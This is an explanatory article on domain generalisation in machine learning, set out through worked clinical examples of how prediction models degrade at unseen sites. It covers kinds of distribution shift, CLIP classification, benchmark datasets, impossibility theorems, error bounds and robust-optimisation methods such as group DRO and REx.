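# Domain generalisation without target-domain data: the assumptions behind the methods and the conditions under which they fail

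## The problem: predicting in a domain that has supplied no data

Domain generalisation is a branch of machine learning that deals with prediction in settings for which there is no training data. A model learns from labelled examples from some places, populations or imaging conditions, and then has to work in another that its builders could not sample. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a 2011 paper by Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott on flow cytometry, a medical technique for measuring cells, though most work since then has used images.

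In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) start with a rural clinic that wants to use a diagnostic tool large research hospitals built from their own records. The tool turns a patient's lab results and vital signs into a score between 0 and 1, where a high score counts as a positive diagnosis, and it does well on the hospitals' own patients. They list what may differ at the clinic: how staff collect specimens, which batch of chemicals they use, and patients' diets, environmental exposures and genes. The problem can also arise between leading hospitals. A predictor built at one can do worse at another than the second hospital's own predictor does. Researchers call this the Harvard-Stanford problem.

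Small sites often cannot collect enough data to solve this problem themselves. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examined a Tennessee network with one urban academic centre and two hospitals in mostly rural communities. The model predicted hospital readmission rather than making a diagnosis, but the same problem arises. The study asked only whether each site could recalibrate the model, meaning bring its stated probabilities into line with what happens to patients. By statistical guidelines, the two small hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 samples but had 3,187 and 905, even though both belong to a large health system. A scoping review, *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, found that rural facilities commonly lack the infrastructure and staff to train or validate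 models.

The loss of accuracy in a new domain varies a great deal. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* reports that such models, in real clinical use, were 82.9% accurate within the country or city where they were developed and 74.1% accurate outside it. Harder cases probably explain little of that gap, because human practitioners' accuracy fell only from 77.3% to 76.3% between the same settings.

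### Domain, risk and pooled training

A domain $d$ is a joint distribution $P_d(x, y)$ of inputs $x$ (such as a patient's measurements or an image) and labels $y$ (such as ill or well, dog or horse). The patients of one hospital form a domain, and so do the images from one camera. A source domain supplies training data. The target domain is the one in which the model will be used, and in domain generalisation it supplies no data before then.

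A predictor $f$ maps an input to a label. Its risk in domain $d$ is its average loss there:

$$R_d(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The aim is to make the risk $R_T(f)$ in the target domain $T$ small. With no sample from $T$, minimising or even estimating $R_T(f)$ requires an assumption about how $T$ relates to the sources.

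The plainest approach ignores domains. Pooled training merges the data of all $N$ source domains and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{\hat R_1(f) + \hat R_2(f) + \dots + \hat R_N(f)}{N}$$

where $\hat R_i(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ on the training examples from source $i$. The literature calls this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and uses it as the baseline for every cleverer method. The formula above, from Zhu and colleagues, gives every source equal weight. Many implementations throw all examples into one heap, which weights each source by its size, and then a big source can drown a small one. When Brown and colleagues pooled the Tennessee records to recalibrate their model, the urban centre made up between 88% and 97% of the data, and the result was very close to using the urban centre's records alone.

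### What can change between domains

Suppose a blood marker is high in 20% of patients at the source hospital. The disease is present in 80% of patients with a high reading and 5% of the rest. The best rule is to classify patients with high readings as ill and the rest as well, which misclassifies 8% of patients. Three clinics adopt this rule.

| Domain | High readings | Ill, if high | Ill, if low | Error of the hospital's rule | Lowest possible error |
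|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source hospital | 20% | 80% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Clinic A: covariate shift | 50% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Clinic B: label shift | 6.5% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2% |
| Clinic C: posterior drift | 20% | 30% | 5% | 18% | 10% |

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, while the distribution of labels given an input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Clinic A sees far more high readings than the hospital, but the probability of each label given a high reading is the same at both. The error rises because patients with high readings are harder to classify, and no other rule based on this marker would do better.

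Label shift means that the proportions of the labels, $P(y)$, change while the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. At the hospital 20% of patients are ill, and at clinic B only 2% are. In both places 80% of the ill and 5% of the healthy have a high reading. At clinic B, healthy people therefore account for about three in four high readings, and the rule with the fewest errors is to classify everyone as healthy, which also shows how poor a measure the error rate can be for a rare disease. The relation of label to input, $P(y \mid x)$, has changed here too, but the new prevalence is the only extra number needed to correct the predictions by Bayes' rule.

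Posterior drift means that the relation between input and label changes across domains, so the best classifier does too. At clinic C, something local, such as a food, raises the marker in healthy people. The hospital's rule now misclassifies 18% of patients, when 10% is achievable, and adjusting a single number cannot fix it. Posterior drift is common in language data, where the "domain" may be the person who supplies the label. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, five annotators rated the sentiment of a sentence about old people's appearance. Two found it very positive, two somewhat positive, and one very negative, so no function of the sentence alone can agree with all five.

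In practice, these kinds of shift occur together when a model moves from one site to another. *Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, perform much worse when scanners, demographics or prevalence differ between clinics. Of these differences, only a change in prevalence by itself resembles textbook label shift.

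None of these definitions measures how severe a shift is. Moving from photographs to pencil sketches is a covariate shift, because the relation between image and label holds (a sketched giraffe is still a giraffe). Yet a network trained on photographs may fail on the sketches, because none of its training images resembled them. The same shift is mild for a model pretrained on thousands of sketches. A shift is therefore strong only relative to a method, when it puts the target outside the domains, transformations, descriptions or pretraining data on which that method relies. For example, training on randomly rotated images prepares a network for a tilted camera but not for an infrared one.

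### What each setting may use

Several neighbouring problems go by similar names. They differ in what the model's builders have from the source domains and from the target.

| Setting | From the sources | From the target |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Labelled data | Inputs, usually unlabelled, before use |
| Source-free domain adaptation | Trained models only | Unlabelled inputs |
| Test-time adaptation | Trained models, sometimes data | Unlabelled inputs as they arrive in use |
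| Zero-shot domain adaptation | Labelled data | A description in words |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data, usually from several domains | Nothing |
| Data-free domain generalisation | Trained models only | Nothing |
| Source-free domain generalisation | No data; a general pretrained model and the class names | Nothing |

The names of these settings are a poor guide to whether a method uses target data. "Zero-shot domain adaptation" uses no target examples, only a phrase such as "driving at night". "Source-free" describes access to the source, not the target. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a "source-fully-free" setting that bars all information from the source but still fits the model to unlabelled target images. *Towards Data-Free Domain Generalization* (Frikha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the data-free setting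 and explicitly distinguished it from source-free adaptation. Source-free adaptation needs examples from a known target, whereas the data-free setting provides only the models that each source's owner trained separately, perhaps because privacy law or commercial secrecy prevents the owners from sharing their data.

Unlabelled target inputs count as target data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes adaptation from generalisation on this basis, because only adaptation methods can use these inputs. The clinics above show why the distinction matters. A list of marker readings from clinic A or B, even without diagnoses, would show that something had changed, because 50% or 6.5% of readings are high there, compared with 20% at the hospital. At clinic C the list would look normal. Not everyone observes the distinction. *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization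 Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision* (2026) has both "generalization" and unlabelled target data in its title. The 2011 formulation also falls on the adaptation side, as Zhu and colleagues point out, because its predictor could use the distribution of unlabelled inputs in the test domain. Most later work no longer allows this.

Test-time adaptation is the easiest setting to confuse with domain generalisation because it uses no target data during training, but the model changes in response to target inputs once it is in use. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), for example, merges models from separate hospitals again for each incoming batch of 16 to 64 samples.

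A hospital with even a modest number of labelled cases has a different and much easier problem. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* describes a hospital that adapts an outside sepsis model with about 1,000 of its own cases. Subpopulation shift, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) define it in *WILDS*, is also a different and easier problem, because every test domain appears in training and only the proportions differ. In domain generalisation, no test domain appears in training.

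### How CLIP classifies from class names

Many of the methods that work without target images rely on the same pretrained model, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a piece of text into a vector of the same dimension. Both vectors are scaled to length 1, and their cosine similarity, which is then equal to their dot product, measures how well the picture and text match. Each training batch contains $N$ image–text pairs (32,768 in the original). The model computes all $N \times N$ similarities between the batch's images and texts, and the loss pushes up the $N$ similarities of true pairs and pushes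 down the $N^2 - N$ similarities of mismatched ones. The model thus learns to match each image to its caption and each caption to its image.

Classification reuses the game. For each class, the user writes a short text, typically "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and the text encoder turns it into a vector $t_k$. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector $v$. The probability of class $k$ is then

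$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(v \cdot t_k / \tau)}{\sum_{m}\exp(v \cdot t_m / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a number learned in training that controls how sharply the model prefers the best match. Say a picture has similarity 0.26 with "a photo of a dog", 0.24 with "a photo of a horse" and 0.20 with "a photo of a guitar". With $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest value that the training allowed, the probabilities come to about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Small differences in similarity decide the answer.

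Radford and colleagues observe that this amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Changing the wording therefore changes the classifier, without using any images. Adding context also clarifies ambiguous class names, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine) and "boxer" (a dog or an athlete). On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the "photo of a" template raised accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates added another 3.5. For satellite pictures, templates of the form "a satellite photo of a" did better. That last template describes a domain as well as a class, and text-driven methods make use of this.

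A user who has no target images cannot assume that CLIP was trained without any, because its training set of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet may well include pictures of the same kind.

### The leave-one-domain-out test and its datasets

Researchers cannot test a method on a domain that nobody has sampled, so they use a sampled domain as a stand-in. In a leave-one-domain-out test, they take a dataset with several domains, train on all but one and measure accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this for each domain and average the results, though the average may conceal a domain on which the method fails.

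The same few datasets recur throughout the literature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz combined the first five below with two artificial sets of handwritten digits in a common test bed called DomainBed.

- PACS: a domain is a style of picture (art, cartoon, photo or sketch). It has 9,991 images in 7 classes.
- VLCS: a domain is one of four existing photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007). It has 10,729 images in 5 classes.
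- OfficeHome: a domain is again a style or origin (art, clipart, product pictures or real photographs), with 15,588 images of 65 kinds of object.
- TerraIncognita: a domain is the location of a camera trap, an automatic camera that photographs passing animals. There are four locations, 24,788 images and 10 classes.
- DomainNet: a domain is one of six styles (clipart, infographic, painting, quick drawing, real photograph or sketch). At 586,575 images in 345 classes it is by far the largest of the five.
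- WILDS: a family of ten datasets from working applications. Depending on the dataset, a domain is a camera trap, a hospital, a laboratory batch, a molecular scaffold, a place and time, a demographic group, a region and year, a country, a product reviewer or a code repository.

The style datasets are convenient but a little artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. WILDS is closer to practice, with 323 cameras in its wildlife dataset and five hospitals in its tumour dataset, but Koh and colleagues included only shifts that substantially reduced a standard model's performance. They list candidates they left out because accuracy held up, including sentiment classification across users of the review site Yelp. WILDS therefore shows that natural shifts can reduce performance, but it provides little evidence of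 how often they do.

The datasets also differ in the kind of shift they contain. In PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, the images look different across domains but the classes keep the same meaning, so one good classifier could in principle serve every domain. A method can therefore score best on all three without being tested on posterior drift. The Amazon reviews in WILDS do contain posterior drift, because two customers can write nearly the same sentence and give different star ratings.

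## Why no method can work without an assumption

Every learning procedure, including any not yet invented, needs an assumption that links the target domain to the source domains, and no amount of source data removes that need.

### Two targets that the source data cannot tell apart

Suppose that all patients at the source hospitals have marker readings below 50, while all patients at a remote clinic have readings above 50. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, use an argument that runs like this when applied to the clinic:

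1. The target's inputs lie where the sources have none. No hospital has ever seen a reading above 50.
2. Two targets are possible, $T$ and $T'$. They have the same inputs and opposite labels. In $T$, say, everyone with a reading above 50 is ill, and in $T'$ everyone is well.
3. The source data fit both. The hospitals' records would look the same whichever target was the real one, and so would a list of the clinic's readings without diagnoses.
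4. A learner has only its data to go on, so it produces the same classifier $f$ in either case.
5. For each patient at the clinic, $f$ is right in one target and wrong in the other.

If $g(x)$ is the label of $x$ in $T$, then $f$ makes an error in $T$ when $f(x) \neq g(x)$ and an error in $T'$ when $f(x) = g(x)$. One of these is always the case, so

$$R_T(f) + R_{T'}(f) = 1$$

The classifier's error rates in the two targets add up to 1, so in at least one target it does no better than a coin toss. The same is true of a learner that uses randomness, because its average error rates also add up to 1. Data from ten more hospitals would not help unless some of their patients had readings above 50.

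We can choose between the two labellings only if the training data cover inputs like the target's or something other than the source data rules one labelling out. A doctor would probably assume that if higher readings go with illness up to 50, they do so above 50 as well. That is a sensible belief about biology, but the hospitals' records do not contain it. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) similarly point out in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* that source data alone cannot show which causal mechanisms will stay the same in the target.

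Restricting the learner to a handful of candidate rules does not help either. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees every label in a finite region of an infinite input space and must then recover the rule everywhere. With more than two candidate rules and a training region of any size, some division of the inputs into seen and unseen makes the learner fail. For example, if there are three yes-or-no rules, at least two must agree on any given input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. A training set made up of those inputs cannot separate the pair. Exact recovery is a stricter requirement than low error, but the paper adds that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. One of its examples is a model that learns five-digit addition perfectly and fails on six digits. A proof that a class of models generalises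 from short inputs to long ones covers only shifts in length.

### A bound on the target error

What would be enough for success? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an answer for one source $S$ and one target $T$. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the hypothesis class, meaning the set of classifiers from which the learner may choose. Then for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$,

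$$R_T(f) \;\le\; R_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The source error $R_S(f)$ needs only labelled source data. The divergence $d(S,T)$ compares the two input distributions:

$$d(S,T) = 2 \max_{h,h' \in \mathcal{F}} \Big| \Pr_{S}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{T}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \Big|$$

The divergence, known in the literature as the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence, compares how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. It is twice the largest gap between these rates over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{F}$. It does not depend on labels or on differences between the domains that affect no classifier in $\mathcal{F}$. For example, if every classifier in the class ignores the brightness of an image, a darker target domain does not increase the divergence.

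The last term is the joint error of the best single classifier:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \big[ R_S(h) + R_T(h) \big]$$

When $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class performs well on both domains, so we cannot expect training on the source to produce a good classifier for the target.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. The target error of $f$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $f$ and $h^*$ disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source inputs by at most half the divergence. The two classifiers can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $R_S(f) + R_S(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

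The clinics from the previous section show how the terms behave and how loose the bound can be. At clinic C, where a local food raises the marker in healthy people, readings have the same distribution as at the source hospital, so the divergence is zero. The best single rule is the hospital's own, with $\lambda$ = 8% + 18% = 26%. The bound is 34%, and the true error is 18%. At clinic A, which has far more high readings, half the divergence is 30% and $\lambda$ is 20.5%. The bound is 58.5%, although the true error is 12.5%.

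Nobody can compute the last two terms without target data, which is a bigger problem for domain generalisation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires unlabelled target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the closer the domains are. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels too, and with enough of those, they remark, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. A richer hypothesis class can lower $\lambda$, but it can only raise the divergence or leave it unchanged, so changing the class does not solve the problem.

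In their own experiments on Amazon product reviews, they left $\lambda$ out, arguing that a single classifier which gives positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight should work for any product. This is a plausible judgement about language, but they did not measure $\lambda$. With clothing reviews as the target, the estimated distance alone was well above one half for both books and DVDs, so the bound gave no useful limit on the error. More distant sources did still lead to higher target error, as the bound predicted.

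### What the impossibility theorems add

An upper bound does not rule out a better method that works without one of its terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that covariate shift with a small divergence is not enough to guarantee success, and neither is covariate shift with a small joint error. In both cases, for any learner and any sample size, there is a labelling of the target that gives the learner an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. These theorems cover every learner that has labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, which is more than domain generalisation allows.

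A small divergence can be misleading. Suppose the source readings are the odd numbers from 1 to 99, all from well patients, and the target readings are the even numbers from 0 to 98, all from ill patients. The learner can choose any rule of the form "ill below some threshold". It picks the rule that labels every patient "well", which makes no errors in the source and is wrong about every patient in the target. Threshold rules can barely separate the two sets of readings, so half the divergence is just 2%. But $\lambda$ is 98%, so the bound gives 0 + 2% + 98% = 100%, which equals the target error. If the target patients had all been well, the learner would have picked the same rule from the same data and made no errors. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no reading occurs in both domains, so none changes its label.

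No real disease alternates between odd and even readings, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the same problem arises in realistic settings. The space of possible inputs is so much larger than any sample that the same input will rarely appear in both domains. Two hospitals, for example, never have scans that match pixel for pixel. Almost any labelling of the target is then consistent with covariate shift. In practice, methods also rely on the assumption that similar inputs have similar labels, and somebody has to decide what counts as similar. In Ben-David, Luu and colleagues' analysis, covariate shift cannot replace a small divergence or a small joint error, and it is redundant when both hold.

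They also examine reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target's inputs. Suppose source readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with patients ill below 70, well from 70 to 90 and ill again above 90, while all target readings are above 90. The best threshold rule for the source is "ill below 70", which misclassifies 10% of source patients and labels every target patient "well". Reweighting makes the learner concentrate on source patients above 90, so it labels every target patient "ill". If the target patients are ill, reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero, but if they are well, it raises the error from zero to 100%. The learner has the same data in both cases, and the joint error is small in both (20% if the target patients are ill, 10% if they are well). Both cases are also consistent with covariate shift if the source and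 target readings above 90 alternate, as in the odd-and-even example.

These theorems are about guarantees. A method may well succeed when the divergence is large, as reweighting does if the patients are ill, but no one can tell from the data beforehand that it will.

### The objection that nobody chooses real domains to be difficult

It is fair to object that real clinics are not chosen by an adversary who wants the classifier to fail. The mature medical systems described earlier lost about nine points of accuracy outside their home region, but they still performed far better than chance. However, "real domains are not that different" is itself an assumption, and a vague one. One way to make it precise is to suppose that domains are random draws from a meta-distribution. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) proves that a finite number of source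 domains is then enough for domain generalisation.

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues respond differently. They let an adversary choose both the sources and the target, and ask less of the learner. Their only assumption is that the hypothesis class contains some classifier with an error of at most $\alpha$ (say 5%) on every one of the $k$ sources. It need not do well in the target. They then fix a slightly larger error $\beta$ and strike out every classifier that exceeds it on any source. The survivors form the benchmark set:

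$$\mathcal{F}_\beta = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_i(f) \le \beta \text{ for every source } i = 1, \dots, k \}$$

The learner's classifier $\hat f$ has to do about as well as the worst survivor, whatever the target turns out to be:

$$R_T(\hat f) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\beta} R_T(f) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } T$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Competing with the worst survivor sounds feeble, but the source data give no reason to prefer one survivor to another, so no stronger promise can rest on them.

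In the following invented example there are three candidate rules and $\beta$ is 10%.

| Rule | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Clinic (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | 8% | 9% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Marker and brand of test kit | 4% | 5% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| Marker and diet | 6% | 6% | 7% | 6% | 25% |

Hospital 3 uses a different brand of kit, which eliminates the rule that relies on the kit. The other two rules remain, and the guarantee for the clinic is 25% plus the tolerance. Pooled training would pick the diet rule, which has the lowest average error, and would get exactly 25%. Adding a fifth hospital whose patients ate differently might eliminate the diet rule too and lower the guarantee to 10%, while adding one just like the first would change nothing.

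The guarantee becomes vacuous when some survivor does very badly in the target. This happens in the two-target argument if the class contains rules that agree at the hospitals and give opposite answers above 50. One survivor is then wrong about everybody at the clinic, so the guarantee is only that the error is at most 100%. This problem probably arises all the time with large neural networks, because they can fit the sources in countless ways that differ elsewhere. Nobody at the hospitals can fill in the last column of the table, so they cannot tell whether the guarantee limits the error to 10% or 100%.

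### How much source data the weaker goal needs

Any survivor meets the guarantee, so it is enough for the learner to find one. The number of labelled examples this takes depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. In the worst case, and ignoring logarithmic factors, Dwork and colleagues find that the learner needs about

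$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta - \alpha)^2} \cdot k \cdot \big(d + \log \tfrac{1}{\delta}\big)$$

source examples in total, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The need therefore grows as $dk$. The factor $k$ is there because a bad rule may fail at one source only. In the hard case they construct, every rule but one fails at exactly one hospital, and each hospital exposes a different group of bad rules. The learner has to take a full-sized sample from all of them.

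The requirement falls sharply if a rule may fail at a small share $\gamma$ of the sources and still count as a survivor. The factor $k$ then becomes $1/\gamma$, so for a fixed $\gamma$ the requirement grows only as $d$, however many sources there are. Any rule that this relaxed benchmark excludes fails at more than a share $\gamma$ of the sources, so a random selection of sources will expose it.

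This reduction in the factor requires many sources. With fewer than 100, a 1% allowance rounds down to no failures. With 323 sources, the number of cameras in the WILDS wildlife data, it permits three failures and cuts the factor from 323 to about 80. A leave-one-domain-out test on PACS has only three sources, so even an allowance of a quarter, the most the theorem covers, permits no failures. The relaxation also weakens the guarantee, because more rules qualify. If a rule in the table may fail at one hospital in four, the test-kit rule qualifies again and the guaranteed bound for the clinic rises from 25% to 40%.

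A few labelled patients from the clinic might seem an easy way out. For the three rules in the table they would be, since fifty patients would usually be enough to tell an error of 10% from one of 40%. In the worst case they are no help. Dwork and colleagues prove that the need for source data stays the same, up to constant factors, until the number of labelled target examples reaches the order of

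$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

At that point the learner can ignore the sources and train on the target alone. With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 1,300 examples, up to a constant factor. Results in practice are often better than this suggests. In experiments with Amazon reviews, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues found that a well-chosen weighting of source and target examples worked better than either kind alone. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a small target sample will make source data useful, but it allows for many cases in which one does.

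### Assumptions that can fill the gap

Anyone who wants more than the conditional guarantee has to assume something that links the sources to the target. The main candidates are these:

- The target is close to the sources. Some work puts a limit on the divergence. Other work supposes that the target is a mixture of the source domains, in which case a classifier's target error cannot exceed its error on the worst source.
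- New domains resemble a sample of old ones, because all of them come from one meta-distribution.
- Some relation between features and label stays the same in every domain. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that a stable mechanism behind the label, with some further conditions, lets source data narrow down the best target prediction without fixing it completely.
- The ways in which domains differ are known, for example as rotations or changes of colour, so that training can imitate them.
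- Metadata such as location or date show how a domain differs from the others.
- Pretraining has already covered the target. This denies that the target's inputs lie where the training data have none, though the labels still have to carry over.
- A text description captures the change, and a pretrained model such as CLIP connects its words to the right features of the images.

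## The assumption that new domains resemble a sample of old ones

The meta-distribution assumption is that there is a large population of possible domains, that the sources are a random sample of it, and that the target is another random draw. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, made this assumption for flow cytometry, where every patient is a domain. The distribution of cells differs between patients, but some tendencies hold for all of them, such as high levels of the marker CD45 on lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. They trained on ten healthy patients whose cells an expert had labelled, and tested on 25 others. A classifier trained on the pooled data misclassified 2.32% of the new patients' cells, while their own method, which also uses the new patient's unlabelled cells, misclassified 2.29%.

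In symbols, a meta-distribution $\mu$ is a probability distribution whose draws are themselves domains:

$$P_1, \dots, P_k, P_T \sim \mu \quad \text{independently}$$

The assumption does not require $\mu$ to be known. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) traces this two-stage sampling, first of domains and then of examples, to work that Baxter published in 1997 and 2000. The assumption concerns only how the source domains came to be in the dataset and puts no limit on how much domains may differ.

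The mixture assumption looks weaker, because it needs neither random sampling nor a population of domains. It supposes that the target is a blend of the sources in unknown proportions:

$$P_T = w_1 P_1 + \dots + w_k P_k, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad w_1 + \dots + w_k = 1$$

A clinic where 70% of patients are like those of hospital 1 and 30% are like those of hospital 2 satisfies the assumption that the target is a mixture of the sources. Under this assumption, the target cannot contain anything absent from every source. If no source hospital has a marker reading above 50, no mixture of them has one either. A new domain drawn from $\mu$ is rarely a mixture of the domains drawn earlier.

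### From the worst source to beyond it

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, picks the classifier whose worst source error is lowest:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \max_i \; R_i(f)$$

On any mixture of the source domains, a classifier's error is a weighted average of its errors on the individual sources, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest when the worst source has all the weight. Minimising the largest source error is therefore the same as minimising the worst error over all mixtures. If the target domain is not a mixture of the sources, the classifier's error on it may exceed the largest source error.

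Suppose three hospitals differ only in their share of elderly patients, which is 10%, 20% and 30%. Rule A is always right about younger patients and wrong about half of the elderly. Rule B is wrong about 8% of younger patients and 28% of the elderly. Rule C is wrong about 15% of each group.

| Rule | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average | Clinic with 60% elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
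| A | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 12% | 14% | 12% | 20% |
| C | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Pooled training picks A, and group DRO picks B. Every mixture of the three hospitals has between 10% and 30% elderly patients, and B's error on these mixtures is at most 14%. At a clinic where 60% of patients are elderly, B's error is 20%, and C would have been the better choice.

Risk extrapolation, or REx, tries to reach such a clinic. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, assume that the target differs from the sources in the same ways as the sources differ from each other, but perhaps by more. They therefore allow negative weights. If each weight may fall as low as $-b$ while the weights still add up to 1, the worst weighted sum is

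$$(1 + kb)\,\max_i R_i(f) \;-\; b \sum_{i} R_i(f)$$

With $b = 0$ this is group DRO. With $b = 1$ and three hospitals, the worst hospital has weight 3 and the other two each have weight −1. Rule A then scores 3 × 15 − 5 − 10 = 30, rule B scores 20 and rule C scores 15, so REx picks C, which has the lowest score. These scores equal the rules' errors at the clinic because applying the same weights to the hospitals' elderly shares gives the clinic's share (3 × 30 − 10 − 20 = 60).

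Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler, more stable and more effective. It penalises the variance of the source errors:

$$\sum_i R_i(f) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_k(f)\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ pushes the errors closer to equality. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that this version lacked a theoretical justification and proposed a slightly different penalty that has one.

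REx extrapolates only in directions in which the source domains already vary. If three hospitals all use the same test kit, their data contain no information about the effect of a new kit. REx can also reduce accuracy. At a clinic where 5% of patients are elderly, rule C still misclassifies 15% of patients, whereas rule A would misclassify 2.5%.

Equal errors may also be the wrong aim, because some domains are harder than others. In the first section's example of covariate shift, the best rule misclassified 8% of patients at the hospital and 12.5% at clinic A. If both were sources, a very large $\beta$ would force their errors to be equal. Using the marker alone, the best rule that achieves this calls one in six patients with low readings ill at random, which raises the error to 20% in both places.

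### What success in a few domains shows

Random sampling allows a kind of inference that mixtures do not. Suppose a developer fixes a model in advance and tries it in $k$ randomly drawn domains, with enough data in each to measure its error. It succeeds in all of them, meaning that its error stays below an agreed limit. If it fails in a share $\gamma$ of all domains, the chance of $k$ successes in a row is $(1-\gamma)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of failures that the result leaves plausible:

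$$\gamma = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

For three domains this is about 63%, and for 60 domains it is just under 5%.

The calculation is invalid if the developer chose the model because it succeeded in those same domains. If 1,000 candidates each fail in half of all domains, about 125 of them will succeed in three random domains by luck, and the developer will pick one of these. A safe bound has to hold for all 1,000 candidates at once, which means replacing 0.05 with 0.05/1,000.

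| Domains, all successes | Failures still plausible: model fixed in advance | Failures still plausible: chosen from 1,000 on the same domains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (training on PACS with one style held out) | 63% | 96% |
| 5 (the same on DomainNet) | 45% | 86% |
| 60 | 5% | 15% |
| 323 (all cameras in the WILDS wildlife data) | 0.9% | 3% |

### How many source domains a learner needs

A neural network's hypothesis class contains infinitely many classifiers, so counting them does not work. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork and colleagues replace the count with the domain shattering dimension. Its definition depends on an error limit and a margin. For example, with a limit of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points, a classifier passes in a domain if its error is below 20% and fails if its error is above 30%. The class shatters a set of domains if, for every way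 of splitting the set in two, some classifier passes in every domain on one side and fails in every domain on the other. The dimension $G$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Suppose there are two hospitals and four rules. One rule has an error of 10% at both hospitals, another has 40% at both, and the other two have 10% at one hospital and 40% at the other, each doing better at a different hospital. These rules shatter the pair, so $G$ is 2, and a rule's success at one hospital doesn't predict its success at the other. Without the two uneven rules, $G$ falls to 1, and a single hospital is enough to tell a good rule from a bad one. The dimension depends on the domains as well as the classifiers. If no classifier's error differs much between domains, $G$ is at most 1, however rich the class is.

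Dwork and colleagues assume that some classifier passes in every domain of the population, with a little to spare. They prove that a learner that minimises the worst source error will then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, exceed the error limit in a share of new domains no larger than about

$$\frac{G + \log(1/\delta)}{k}$$

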